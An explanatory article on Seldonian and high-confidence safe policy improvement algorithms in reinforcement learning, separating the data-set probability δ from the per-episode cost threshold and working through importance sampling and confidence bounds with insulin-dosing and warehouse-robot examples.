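# The two layers of probability in high-confidence safe policy improvement

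## What does a high-confidence policy improvement algorithm do?

A high-confidence policy improvement algorithm is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. It uses records of how an existing decision rule has performed to search for a better one. It has a statistical guarantee that, with probability at least 1−δ, it will not return an unsafe rule. The user chooses δ, often 0.05. If the records don't provide enough evidence for a change, the algorithm returns only "No Solution Found".

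That promise involves two kinds of chance. One affects which records exist, and the other affects what happens each time someone uses the new rule.

### States, actions and costs

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals, and a device called a bolus calculator works out the dose. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), and too little leaves blood sugar too high. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) uses a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes as a test case, and a simplified version of it is enough to explain the basic terms.

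The state is the situation at the moment of decision, such as the current blood sugar reading and the carbohydrate in the meal. The action is the dose. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so the bolus calculator is a policy. A trajectory, or episode, is one complete run of a policy, here one day of meals and injections.

Each step of a trajectory also yields a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. The return of a trajectory τ adds these up:

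R(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy's expected return is the average of R(τ) over all the trajectories the policy might produce, weighted by each trajectory's probability.

Cost works the same way but measures harm. In the simplest scheme, a day scores 1 if hypoglycaemia occurs and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected cost is then the share of days with hypoglycaemia if the patient followed it indefinitely in an unchanging environment. A threshold c sets the highest expected cost that counts as safe. With c = 0.10, a policy that leads to hypoglycaemia on 8% of days still counts as safe.

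The assumption that the environment doesn't change can fail. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a doctoral dissertation, gives the example of bacteria that become resistant to a drug after doctors have collected the treatment records. An algorithm that learns from those records will be too optimistic about the drug.

### Why learn from old data?

Reinforcement learning usually proceeds by trial and error, which is harmless in a video game but can injure a patient. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lists other applications where running a bad policy is costly or dangerous, including automatic dosing of the anaesthetic propofol and the control of neural prostheses. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) adds that mistakes can last, because many systems run on large numbers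 of separate devices that nobody can patch quickly, and because the outcome of a treatment in crop management or clinical tests may take years to appear.

In many such fields, though, people already use some policy and record its results. Thomas gives the example of doctors treating a sometimes fatal disease. Their treatment habits amount to a policy, and their case files record the results. An algorithm can use these files to propose a different policy without trying it on anyone.

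The behaviour policy is the one that generated the data, and the baseline policy is the existing one that a new policy must not fall below. These are often the same, and *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) uses the two names interchangeably. But they can differ. In one of Thomas's experiments on choosing web advertisements, the policy in use supplied 90% of the data and a policy that picked at random supplied the other 10%, a mixture he describes as common in industry. The baseline also isn't always written down. When people make the decisions, as in pharmaceutical tests, the records show what they did but not the rule they followed. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates that rule from the data.

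### Split, candidate, test

Most of these algorithms share a design that Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, set out for reinforcement learning:

1. Split the recorded trajectories at random into two parts. They put one fifth in the first part and four fifths in the second.

2. Use the first part to choose a single candidate policy. The search looks for a high estimated return, but only among policies that it predicts will pass the coming test.

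3. Run a safety test on the second part. From these trajectories the algorithm computes an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost, by a method whose bounds are correct with probability at least 1−δ.

4. If the bound is at or below c, return the candidate. Otherwise return No Solution Found (NSF).

(The 2015 paper works with returns instead of costs, so its test asks whether a lower bound on the expected return reaches a required level. The logic is the same with the signs reversed.)

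Suppose there are 1,000 days of insulin records and c is 0.10. The algorithm uses 200 of the days to find a dosing rule that looks good. It then uses the other 800 to estimate the rule's expected cost at 0.07, with a 95% upper bound of 0.09. Because the bound is below c, it returns the rule. If the bound had been 0.11, the algorithm would have returned NSF, even with the same estimate. NSF means that the algorithm could not rule out, at the confidence the user asked for, that the rule is unsafe, so the rule may still be safe.

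The algorithm can test a new dosing rule using data from days when the patient was following another one. It uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to the old trajectories that the new rule would have made more likely.

The two parts of the data must not overlap, because a search through many policies tends to pick ones that look good on the searched data by chance. Thomas and colleagues illustrate the problem with an algorithm that tests two policies on the same data and returns one if either passes. Each test wrongly passes an unsafe policy with probability at most δ, but the algorithm errs if either test does, so its error rate can reach 2δ. A realistic search covers far more than two policies. Testing only one candidate, once, on data the search didn't use removes the problem.

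An algorithm with only a few candidate policies can avoid splitting its data by making the bounds strict enough to hold for all of them at once. The insulin experiment in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* did this with a small fixed set of alternatives.

In the split design, the guarantee depends only on the safety test. Even if candidate selection is crude or uses a poor model of the patient, the probability of returning an unsafe policy stays at or below δ. Poor candidates do make the algorithm less useful, because they fail the test and the user sees NSF more often. The search therefore includes a prediction of whether a candidate will pass, which takes into account how many trajectories the test will have and which kind of bound it will use. With little data, the search tends to overfit, finding a policy that seems certain to pass but then fails. Thomas and colleagues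 reduce this problem by considering only mixtures of the new policy and the initial one, which keeps the candidate from differing too much from the initial policy.

When an algorithm returns NSF, the baseline policy usually stays in place. NSF therefore counts as safe by convention, which only suits problems where carrying on as before is acceptable. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the framework may not apply if someone has to make a new decision whatever the data show. Under this convention, an algorithm that always returns NSF is safe but useless, so Thomas says a good algorithm should be safe and should also return good policies often.

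The algorithm aims for high probability rather than certainty. *AI Safety*, the UMass Amherst research group's plain-language account, explains that an algorithm required to be certain could never act, because no finite set of records rules out every possibility of harm.

### The Seldonian constraint

The general form of the promise is a single line:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

It is read as "the probability that g of a of D is at most zero is at least one minus delta." The symbols mean the following.

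- D is the data, meaning the complete set of recorded trajectories that the algorithm receives.

- a is the algorithm, treated as a function that turns a data set into an output.

- a(D) is that output, either a policy or NSF.

- g is the user's measure of undesirable behaviour, set up so that a value above zero means unsafe. For a policy π, one natural choice is g(π) = (expected cost of π) − c. For NSF, g is zero or less by definition.

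- δ is the largest probability of an unsafe output that the user will accept, and 1−δ is the confidence level.

- Pr is a probability over the data sets that the algorithm might have received.

In the insulin experiment, if each day with low blood sugar counts as 1, g is the probability of such a day under the new policy minus its probability under the initial policy. This is the same formula as before, with c set to the initial policy's expected cost. The user has to be able to recognise days with low blood sugar in the records but does not need to know which dosing rules cause them.

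Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian if it satisfies the constraint. The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. They call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as that an average of finitely many observations follows a normal distribution exactly.

The constraint applies to algorithms, not to individual policies. The supplement to the paper explains this choice by showing why two alternatives fail. The first, requiring a given policy to be safe with probability at least 1−δ, fails because the policy's expected cost either is above c or is not, so the probability is 0 or 1. The requirement then reduces to "choose a safe policy", which nobody can do without already knowing which policies are safe.

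Letting the algorithm instead choose freely among all policies that the data support as safe with confidence 1−δ brings back the problem of repeated testing. With |Θ| policies to choose from, the probability of choosing an unsafe one can be as high as min(1, δ|Θ|). At δ = 0.05, this reaches 1 with twenty policies, which leaves no guarantee. Applying the constraint to the whole procedure, including the search, avoids both problems.

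It also changes who does the work. In ordinary machine learning the algorithm looks for a solution θ that maximises some objective f(θ), and the user has to build any safety requirement into f or into the list of permitted solutions. A Seldonian optimisation problem is one that the designer faces, before any data arrive:

maximise f(a) over algorithms a, subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for i = 1, …, n

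Here f measures how useful an algorithm is, and each of the n constraints has its own definition of harm gᵢ and its own δᵢ. Each constraint holds separately, so a user who needs several to hold together must combine them into one. Designers can rarely find the best possible algorithm, and the framework does not require it. They must satisfy the constraints and make f as large as they can. The user then supplies g and δ, and the guarantee does not cover any harm left out of g.

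### How the idea developed

Earlier work had proved that policies could improve with high probability. Conservative policy iteration, from 2002, is the main example, but Thomas and colleagues found that it needed impractical amounts of data. Their two 2015 papers made the idea usable. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* supplied the bound, which uses old trajectories to set a high-confidence lower limit on how well an untried policy will perform. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* used the bound in a search for better policies and added the split and NSF. With δ at 0.05, its algorithms wrongly declared a policy safe in fewer than 0.6% of cases on a standard control problem, and never in a small grid world or in a marketing task built on real data. Those figures suggest that the algorithms are more cautious than δ requires, and so need more data than they otherwise would.

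Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, objected to the all-or-nothing outcome. A new policy may be clearly better in states with plenty of data and doubtful elsewhere, and a test of the whole policy can then reject the good changes along with the doubtful ones. They proposed improving the policy where their model of the environment is accurate and keeping the baseline in other states. Finding the best such policy is computationally intractable in general, so they offered an approximation. Laroche and colleagues (2019) proposed a simpler method, SPIBB, which copies the baseline's action probabilities wherever the data are scarce.

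Later in 2019, the *Science* paper by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues supplied the general framework. It treats the earlier methods as special cases in which the only harm is a fall in expected return. The insulin experiment shows why a separate measure of harm is useful. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective already penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian version never proposed such a policy in 200 simulated trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

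*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) cites later work that extends Seldonian algorithms to environments that change over time and to several objectives at once. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate a policy that somebody else has already trained.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies almost the same design to language models. The policy is the model, an episode is one reply to one prompt, and a second trained model scores each reply for harmfulness. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, the algorithm never returned a model that was unsafe by that score. This is encouraging but modest evidence, since an algorithm that failed 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of no failures in 30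 independent trials. Every candidate also passed its safety test, so the trials include no case of the algorithm rejecting one.

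## What is random in the statement that a policy is safe with probability 1−δ?

The constraint Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1−δ shows one probability, but there is also an average inside g, because g compares a policy's expected cost with the threshold c. In full, the constraint is:

Pr_D( E_τ[C(τ) | π = a(D)] ≤ c ) ≥ 1 − δ

C(τ) is the cost of a single trajectory. E_τ averages that cost over the trajectories that one fixed policy might produce, so it accounts for trajectory randomness. Pr_D is a probability over data randomness, meaning the chance in which data set the algorithm receives.

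### A warehouse robot

Suppose a company wants a better control policy for a warehouse robot and has logs from the existing one. An episode is one shift. Its cost is 1 if the robot injures someone during the shift and 0 otherwise. The company sets c = 0.001, so a safe policy injures someone on at most one shift in 1,000 on average, and it sets δ = 0.05. The formula then works from the inside out:

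1. Run the algorithm on one data set. The output is a single policy or No Solution Found (NSF).

2. If the output is a policy, imagine running it for an unlimited number of shifts in the same warehouse. The share of shifts with an injury is its expected cost, say 0.0008. The luck of individual shifts disappears into this average.

3. Compare the expected cost with c. Since 0.0008 is below 0.001, the policy is safe.

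4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for every data set that the company might have collected, giving likelier data sets more weight. The share that ends with an unsafe policy must be at most 5%.

The company has only one data set, so step 4 is hypothetical. Once the logs exist, the policy is fixed, and whether it meets the threshold is no longer random. The company can't directly observe whether it does, because step 2 would take an unlimited number of shifts.

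The algorithm may use its own random numbers, for instance to split the logs into two parts. Thomas and colleagues count these numbers as part of the data set D. Two companies with identical logs but different random splits therefore have different data sets in this sense, and they may get different policies.

The permitted injury rate is c, so lowering c from 0.001 to 0.0001 requires a safer robot. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 leaves that rate unchanged but requires stronger evidence that the robot meets it.

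### A thousand companies

To picture data randomness, imagine 1,000 companies with identical warehouses, robots and existing policies. Each company collects its own logs and runs the same algorithm with the same c and δ. The logs differ by luck. In one warehouse a worker happened to step in front of the robot during the recorded shifts, and in another nobody did. The algorithm therefore gives different companies different outputs, perhaps like this:

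- 600 companies get NSF and keep the existing policy.

- 360 companies get a new policy with an expected cost of 0.001 or less.

- 40 companies get a new policy with an expected cost above 0.001.

The algorithm failed for 4% of the companies, which fits the guarantee. An algorithm with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would also fit, but its failure count would vary around 50 from one repetition to the next, with a standard deviation of about 7.

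Trajectory randomness affects what happens once the companies start using their policies. A policy with an expected cost of 0.0008 is safe by the company's definition, but if shifts are independent, it has a 55% chance of at least one injury in 1,000 shifts, which is roughly a year at three shifts a day. Another company's unsafe policy, with an expected cost of 0.002, still has about a 14% chance of no injuries over the same period. So neither a single injury nor a year without one proves whether the algorithm succeeded.

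The guarantee also does not limit how bad the 40 unsafe policies can be. A policy that injures someone on 0.11% of shifts counts as one failure, and so does a policy that injures someone on half of them.

### What the Seldonian authors say is random

In the supplement to their *Science* paper, Thomas and colleagues call the question of which terms are random "a common point of confusion". They explain that the data set D is random. The returned solution a(D) depends on D, so both it and its amount of undesirable behaviour, g(a(D)), are random too. For any particular solution θ, though, g(θ) is a fixed number.

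The constraint means that if someone drew a large number of complete training data sets and ran the algorithm on each, at most roughly 100δ% of the resulting solutions would behave undesirably. Each repetition redraws the whole collection of logs, not just a single shift within it.

They compare this with "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a standard theory of when a learning algorithm's results carry over to new examples. In a PAC guarantee, "probably" refers to the randomness of the training data and "approximately correct" to a low error rate on new examples. In the warehouse, δ corresponds to "probably" and c to "approximately".

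Their own example is a neural network that classifies tumours as benign or malignant. A user might define g so that a network is acceptable only if its probability of calling a malignant tumour benign is at most 0.1%. The 0.1% is about tumours and sits inside g, while δ is about training sets. With δ = 0.05, at most 5% of training sets would lead the algorithm to return a network that misses the 0.1% target. (The supplement's last sentence on this example switches from false negatives to false positives. This looks like a slip, and it doesn't affect the argument.)

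Experiments on these algorithms estimate the failure rate in the same way. The insulin study counted trials that returned an unsafe policy, not days with low blood sugar. Chittepu and colleagues built the training sets for their 30 language-model trials by resampling 1,000 examples at a time, and measured each resulting model's average harmfulness on a large separate data set. The separate data set represents the unlimited shifts of step 2. The resampled training sets represent the 1,000 companies, but imperfectly, because resampling reuses existing examples instead of collecting new ones.

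### Readings that don't fit the formula

The guarantee for the warehouse is that, before anyone collects the logs, there is at least a 95% chance that the algorithm will not return a policy that injures someone on more than one shift in 1,000, on average. Shorter statements of this guarantee tend to be inaccurate.

The 5% is a share of data sets, so it does not mean that 5% of shifts cause an injury. The number that applies to shifts is c, which is fifty times smaller. Nor is 5% a worst case, because the guarantee puts no upper limit on the injury rate of an unsafe policy. To get a limit of 5% of shifts, the company would have to set c = 0.05, and it would still need δ to bound the probability that the algorithm returns a policy that exceeds that limit.

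Saying "95% of shifts are safe" is the same mistake, but harder to notice because it sounds cautious. At least 99.9% of shifts pass without an injury under a safe policy, but the share could be 90% or lower under an unsafe one.

The probability applies before a policy is returned. A returned policy is either safe or unsafe, however g is defined, so the guarantee does not mean "this policy is 95% likely to be safe." Someone can still hold a degree of belief that the policy is safe, but that requires a different calculation.

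Some of the early terminology makes it easy to mistake 1−δ for a property of the policy. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues apply the word "safe" to policies as well as to algorithms. They call a policy safe if they can ensure, with confidence 1−δ, that it reaches the required performance. They add that calling a policy safe is a statement about their belief given the data, not about the policy itself.

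A safe policy can still injure people, so the statement doesn't mean "There is a 95% chance that nobody gets hurt." The company with an expected cost of 0.0008 has only a 45% chance of an injury-free year. The quoted sentence would be roughly right if an episode were a whole year of 1,000 shifts, the cost were 1 for any injury during the year, and c were 0.05. Every safe policy would then have at least a 95% chance of an injury-free year. That requirement is much stricter, at about one injury in 20,000 shifts. The algorithm would also need many recorded years to test it directly, and the 95% would still hold only for the data sets on which the algorithm doesn't fail.

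Because the algorithm can return NSF instead of a new policy, fewer than 95% of companies may get a safe new policy. In the example, only 36% do. The 5% limit applies to all companies, not just those that get a new policy, so 40 of the 400 returned policies in the example (10%) can be unsafe.

### Published descriptions

The researchers' own descriptions are sometimes ambiguous. UMass Amherst's overview page says that users can set a maximum for "the probability that they produce undesirable behavior", where "they" refers to Seldonian algorithms. A tutorial on the same website says that a solution θ produces undesirable behaviour if and only if g(θ) > 0. Under that definition, the overview correctly describes a limit on the probability that the algorithm returns an unsafe solution. But someone who reads only the overview will probably think "undesirable behavior" means an event such as an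 injury.

The phrase "undesirable behaviour" had two meanings from early on. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an early version of the 2019 *Science* paper, describes δ as a limit on the probability of undesirable behaviour, meaning a policy that makes low blood sugar more common. A few pages later, it suggests scoring a day of insulin treatment as −1 if undesirable behaviour occurred, meaning low blood sugar on that day. The *Science* paper keeps both uses.

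The everyday reading is correct if g is defined with c = 0, so that a warehouse policy is safe only if it never injures anyone. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy that goes on to injure someone is then at most δ. But data alone could hardly ever establish that a policy will never injure anyone. Even if the company watched the new policy for 10,000 shifts without an injury, the 95% upper bound on its injury rate would still be about 0.0003, so an algorithm with no other information would return NSF every time.

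The overview's wording works better for fairness, where the harm belongs to a whole model. Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. They treated a model as unfair if its average prediction errors for men and women differed by more than 0.05 grade points. No single prediction can be unfair in this sense, so "the probability of unfair behaviour" can only mean the probability of returning an unfair model. (This example does have a trap of its own. Both the permitted difference and δ are 0.05, but one is in grade points and the other is a share of training sets.)

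UMass Amherst describes the guarantee for insulin more carefully, saying that with high probability the algorithm will not change the controller in a way that increases the frequency of hypoglycaemia. This wording separates the chance involved in the data ("high probability") from the chance involved in what happens on each day ("frequency").

*Conformal Policy Control* describes Seldonian algorithms as letting users specify constraints such as "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%." This is a reasonable constraint on a policy if g is the probability of harm in an episode minus 0.05. In the warehouse, it would allow an injury on one shift in twenty. The 5% is then c, and the user still has to choose δ. The paper goes on to say, correctly, that with probability at least 1−δ the deployed policy satisfies the constraints. The quoted example is wrong only if the reader takes the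 5% to be δ, which is an easy mistake because 0.05 is a common choice for δ.

The quoted sentence fits the paper's own method more closely. The method's guarantee uses a single number to limit the average loss over both the data and the new situations the policy meets, apart from a correction term for how much the result depends on any one data point. Ignoring the correction, an average limit of 0.001 would still allow 10 of the 1,000 companies to get policies that injure someone on 10% of shifts, if the policies at the other 990 caused no injuries.

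### Chance constraints and the other δ

"At most 5% of shifts cause an injury" is the correct reading of a different formula, which also contains 1−δ. A chance constraint, an idea from the 1950s, has the form

Pr_W( g(θ, W) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is a fixed solution and W is the situation it will face, drawn from a distribution that the user knows. In Thomas and colleagues' example, θ is a neural network that controls a robot, W is the robot's environment, and g is above zero if the robot harms a human. Because the user knows the distribution, they can in principle calculate the probability of harm for every network and list the networks that meet the limit. They do not rely on a sample of data that could mislead them, so there is no data randomness.

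The same would be true in the warehouse if an engineer had an exact probability model of every shift. The engineer could calculate that a policy's expected cost is 0.0008 and would have no confidence level to report. Data randomness arises because nobody has such a model, so the company has to rely on a limited set of logs.

Reinforcement learning has its own version of this constraint. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) call a policy "(1−δ)-safe" if, with probability at least 1−δ, it stays within a set of safe states for the whole trajectory. Their δ refers to randomness in the trajectory, so it has the same role as c. If the safe states are those in which the robot has injured nobody, a warehouse policy that just meets the threshold is 0.999-safe. A 0.95-safe policy could injure someone on one shift in twenty.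 Chen and colleagues learn policies from samples, without knowing how the environment behaves, but their definition applies to a finished policy and doesn't specify how likely the learning is to produce a safe one.

Chen and colleagues also point out that a policy can meet a limit on expected cost while committing a violation in every trajectory, as long as the total amount stays low enough. The warehouse example avoids this by using a cost of 0 or 1 per shift, which makes the expected cost equal to the probability of an injury. Language-model scores don't have this property. Chittepu and colleagues define g as the average harmfulness score over prompts and replies, minus a tolerance τ, so a model can meet the limit while some of its replies score far above τ.

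The choice of time unit also matters. Suppose the company measured the share of minutes with an injury, and a shift lasts 480 minutes. A policy could be free of injuries in 99.9% of minutes and still injure someone on 48% of shifts, if each injury affects one minute and no shift has two. Chen and colleagues use the result that the share of bad episodes stays at or below δ if the average share of bad steps is at most δ divided by the number of steps per episode. For the warehouse, that limit is about two bad minutes in a million.

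Some recent papers use separate symbols for the two kinds of chance. *SMC-ES* (2026), which describes a method for producing verified control policies, defines an "(ε, δ)-solution". For such a policy, with confidence at least 1−δ, the probability of a scenario in which it breaks a safety constraint or earns less than a stated reward is at most ε. The warehouse company would set ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05.

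Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train robots on fresh runs of the current policy instead of old logs. They use δ for the permitted probability that a run leaves the safe set, and δ̄ for the risk that a limited number of runs gives misleading estimates at one update. Over K updates, their guarantee holds with probability at least 1−Kδ̄, within a margin of error that shrinks with more runs and less biased estimates. Their formula for the number of runs depends on δ̄ and not on δ. Lowering δ̄ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises that number by at most about 37% and leaves the robot's permitted failure rate unchanged.

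The table shows how much the notation varies.

| Source | Limit on what happens when the policy runs | Limit on the risk from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | inside g (c in the warehouse) | δ |
| Chittepu and colleagues | τ, an average score | δ |
| *SMC-ES* | ε | δ |
| Chen and colleagues | δ | none in the definition |
| Mestres and colleagues | δ | δ̄ for each update |

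## How does a safety test turn old data into a confidence level?

The safety test computes an upper bound on the candidate policy's expected cost from trajectories that a different policy produced. It reweights those trajectories to estimate the expected cost, then adds a margin to allow for randomness in the data.

### Reweighting old trajectories

Suppose the warehouse robot decides once per shift whether to slow down at a blind corner. The existing policy slows down on half of all shifts, and the candidate would do so on 90%. In 10,000 recorded shifts, there were 2 injuries in the 5,000 shifts when the robot slowed down and 22 in the 5,000 when it kept its speed.

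The candidate would make slow shifts 1.8 times as common (0.9/0.5) and fast shifts 0.2 times as common (0.1/0.5). Each injury on a slow shift therefore counts as 1.8, and each injury on a fast shift as 0.2. The weighted total is 2 × 1.8 + 22 × 0.2 = 8, so the candidate's estimated injury rate is 0.0008 per shift, compared with 0.0024 for the existing policy.

A real shift contains many decisions, so the weight has to compare the probabilities of whole trajectories. Write β for the behaviour policy and π for the candidate. The probability of a trajectory τ under π is a product:

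Pr(τ | π) = p(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × …

The p terms describe the warehouse: how a shift begins, and what happens after each action. Nobody knows them, but they are the same whichever policy controls the robot. They cancel when one trajectory probability is divided by the other:

w(τ) = Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | β) = [π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T)/β(a_T|s_T)]

Only the action probabilities remain, and the company can look those up for both policies. Multiplying and dividing by Pr(τ | β) then gives the importance sampling identity:

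E[C(τ) | π] = Σ Pr(τ | π) C(τ) = Σ Pr(τ | β) w(τ) C(τ) = E[w(τ) C(τ) | β]

The left side is the candidate's expected cost. The right side is an average over trajectories from the existing policy. The company has logs of such trajectories, so the mean of w(τ)C(τ) over the logs is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's expected cost, meaning it is correct on average over repeated data sets. Thomas proves that the cancellation also holds for robots that observe only part of their surroundings, because the probabilities of what they observe cancel too.

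### Why the weights grow

The ratios multiply, so small differences between two policies become large ones over a long trajectory. If the candidate is 1.5 times as likely as the old policy to take each of 20 actions, the weight is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

Suppose the robot chooses between two actions at each of 20 steps. The old policy picks each with probability 0.5, and the candidate picks one of them with probability 0.75. The weights still average exactly 1, but the median weight is only about 0.06, and a trajectory with the maximum weight occurs about once in a million shifts. Most data sets will miss the heaviest trajectories. An estimate from such data is usually too low and occasionally far too high.

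Thomas gives a more extreme example from a small grid world, where the old policy chose among four moves at random for up to 100 steps. The largest possible weight was close to 4¹⁰⁰, a number with 61 digits. Roughly 70% of the weighted returns from 500,000 trajectories were close to zero, and the largest was about 68. Their mean still matched the true value of 0.900 to three decimal places. Despite this accuracy, any margin that depends on the largest possible weight would be far too wide to be useful.

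One partial remedy is to weight each reward only by the actions that came before it, since later actions can't have affected it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) use this per-step version in most of their applications at Adobe because its estimates vary less and are still unbiased.

### How wide must the margin be?

The simplest margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963. Take n independent values X₁, …, Xₙ, each between 0 and b, with the same true mean μ. With probability at least 1−δ,

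μ ≤ (average of the Xᵢ) + b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

The inequality holds for any distribution with the assumed range. To halve the margin, the company needs four times as much data. If the range b is ten times larger, the company needs a hundred times as much data for the same margin.

In the best case for the warehouse, the company has recorded shifts under the candidate itself, so every weight is 1, and there were no injuries. The average is 0 and b is 1, so the candidate passes if √(ln 20 / 2n) is at most 0.001. That takes about 1.5 million shifts, or nearly 1,400 years for one robot working three shifts a day. If the shifts come from the old policy and weights can reach 10, the number of shifts required rises to 150 million.

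This is far more than necessary. If the true injury rate were above 0.001, the probability of n shifts without an injury would be below 0.999ⁿ. This bound falls below 5% at n = 2,995, so about 3,000 injury-free shifts are enough. In general, after n trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event's probability is about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

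The two answers differ by a factor of about 500 because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every distribution between 0 and b, including one where half the shifts end in injury and outcomes have a variance of 0.25. When injuries happen on one shift in 1,000, the variance is only about 0.001, so averages are much more stable. The exact calculation uses the fact that each cost is either 0 or 1, so its margin shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n. The ratio between the two requirements is roughly 1/(2c), so the gap widens as the threshold c gets stricter.

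An empirical Bernstein bound, which Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, comes between them. It uses the variance V measured in the data:

μ ≤ (average of the Xᵢ) + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1))

With no injuries, V is 0 and only the last term remains. The table shows how many injury-free shifts each method would need.

| Bound | Shifts under the candidate | Shifts under the old policy, weights up to 10 |
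|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1.5 million | 150 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | 8,600 | 86,000 |
| Exact binomial | 3,000 | 30,000 |

The last entry needs an extra step because weighted costs can take values other than 0 and 1. If no weight can exceed 10, the candidate's injury rate is at most ten times the old policy's. The company can therefore use the rule of three to show that the old policy's rate is at most 0.0001, which would mean the candidate's is at most 0.001.

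Even 3,000 shifts is optimistic, because it assumes no injuries. A safe robot with a true injury rate of 0.0008 has only a 9% chance of completing 3,000 shifts without an injury, while one with a rate of 0.0001 has a 74% chance. A safe candidate will pass the test reliably only if the company has more data or the candidate's injury rate is well below the threshold.

### Capping the heavy tail

In long trajectories, the largest possible weight is so big that Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds are both useless. Thomas and colleagues solved this problem in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* by capping the weighted returns. They work with returns between 0 and 1, and look for a lower bound on the candidate's expected return:

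1. Compute the weighted return Xᵢ = w(τᵢ)R(τᵢ) for each recorded trajectory.

2. Set aside one twentieth of the trajectories and use them to choose a cap k. The best cap is the one that should give the highest lower bound on the remaining data.

3. In the remaining data, replace every Xᵢ above k with k. Call the results Yᵢ.

4. Apply the empirical Bernstein bound to the Yᵢ. Their range is k, however large the original weights could have been.

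With a single cap, the bound is as follows, where n is the number of remaining trajectories and V is now the variance of the Yᵢ:

μ ≥ (average of the Yᵢ) − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7k ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1))

The proof relies on the fact that capping never raises an average, so any number below the mean of the capped values is also below the mean of the original values. A low cap discards real return and a high cap widens the margin, so the choice greatly affects how useful the bound is. It doesn't affect whether the bound is valid, as long as the cap doesn't depend on the data in steps 3 and 4. Thomas contrasts this with an earlier method by Bottou and colleagues, which is only approximate because it sets the cap at the fifth-largest weight in the same data.

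Thomas and colleagues tested the bound on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. They used 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, although values above a billion were possible. The 95% lower bounds on the new policy's expected return were very different:

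| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Capped returns | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The last two bounds carry no information, since no return can be below 0. Anderson's inequality, from 1969, gives a better bound because it depends on the largest value observed instead of the largest possible. But unlike the capped bound, it requires all the trajectories to come from one behaviour policy. The best cap for the capped bound was around 100.

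Another test used an advertising problem, with a simulator built from the records of a large company's website. The old policy's expected return was about 0.0765 clicks per user, and the new policy's was about 0.086. With 2 million trajectories from the old policy, the 95% lower bound on the new policy's expected return was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. With 5 million it was 0.0803. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect this much data, but *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) concludes that the method needs too much data for robotics and similar fields.

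The capped bound is still cautious. In a million simulated trials on a heavy-tailed distribution, Thomas found that it was never wrong, even though δ was set to allow errors in up to 5% of them. Many researchers therefore use Student's t-test or bootstrap bounds, which need less data but hold only approximately.

When lower values of the quantity are better, the safety test needs an upper bound, and capping large values would hide the worst outcomes. Thomas recommends reversing the scale before applying the weights. In the warehouse, a shift without an injury would score 1 and a shift with one would score 0. A lower bound of 0.9992 on the expected score then gives an upper bound of 0.0008 on the injury rate.

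Newer methods replace the cap with a betting argument. If the true mean is m, someone who bets against that claim on fair terms has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying their stake by 20. If a betting strategy would have done so on the recorded data, the company can reject m with 95% confidence. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that the maximum weight no longer multiplies the margin directly, so the bound can be much tighter when the weighted values vary little. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) compared the betting bound with an empirical Bernstein bound in 100 simulations of 10,000 heavy-tailed observations each. The Bernstein bound fluctuated whenever a very large weight appeared, while the betting bound stayed stable.

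### Protecting against a lucky candidate

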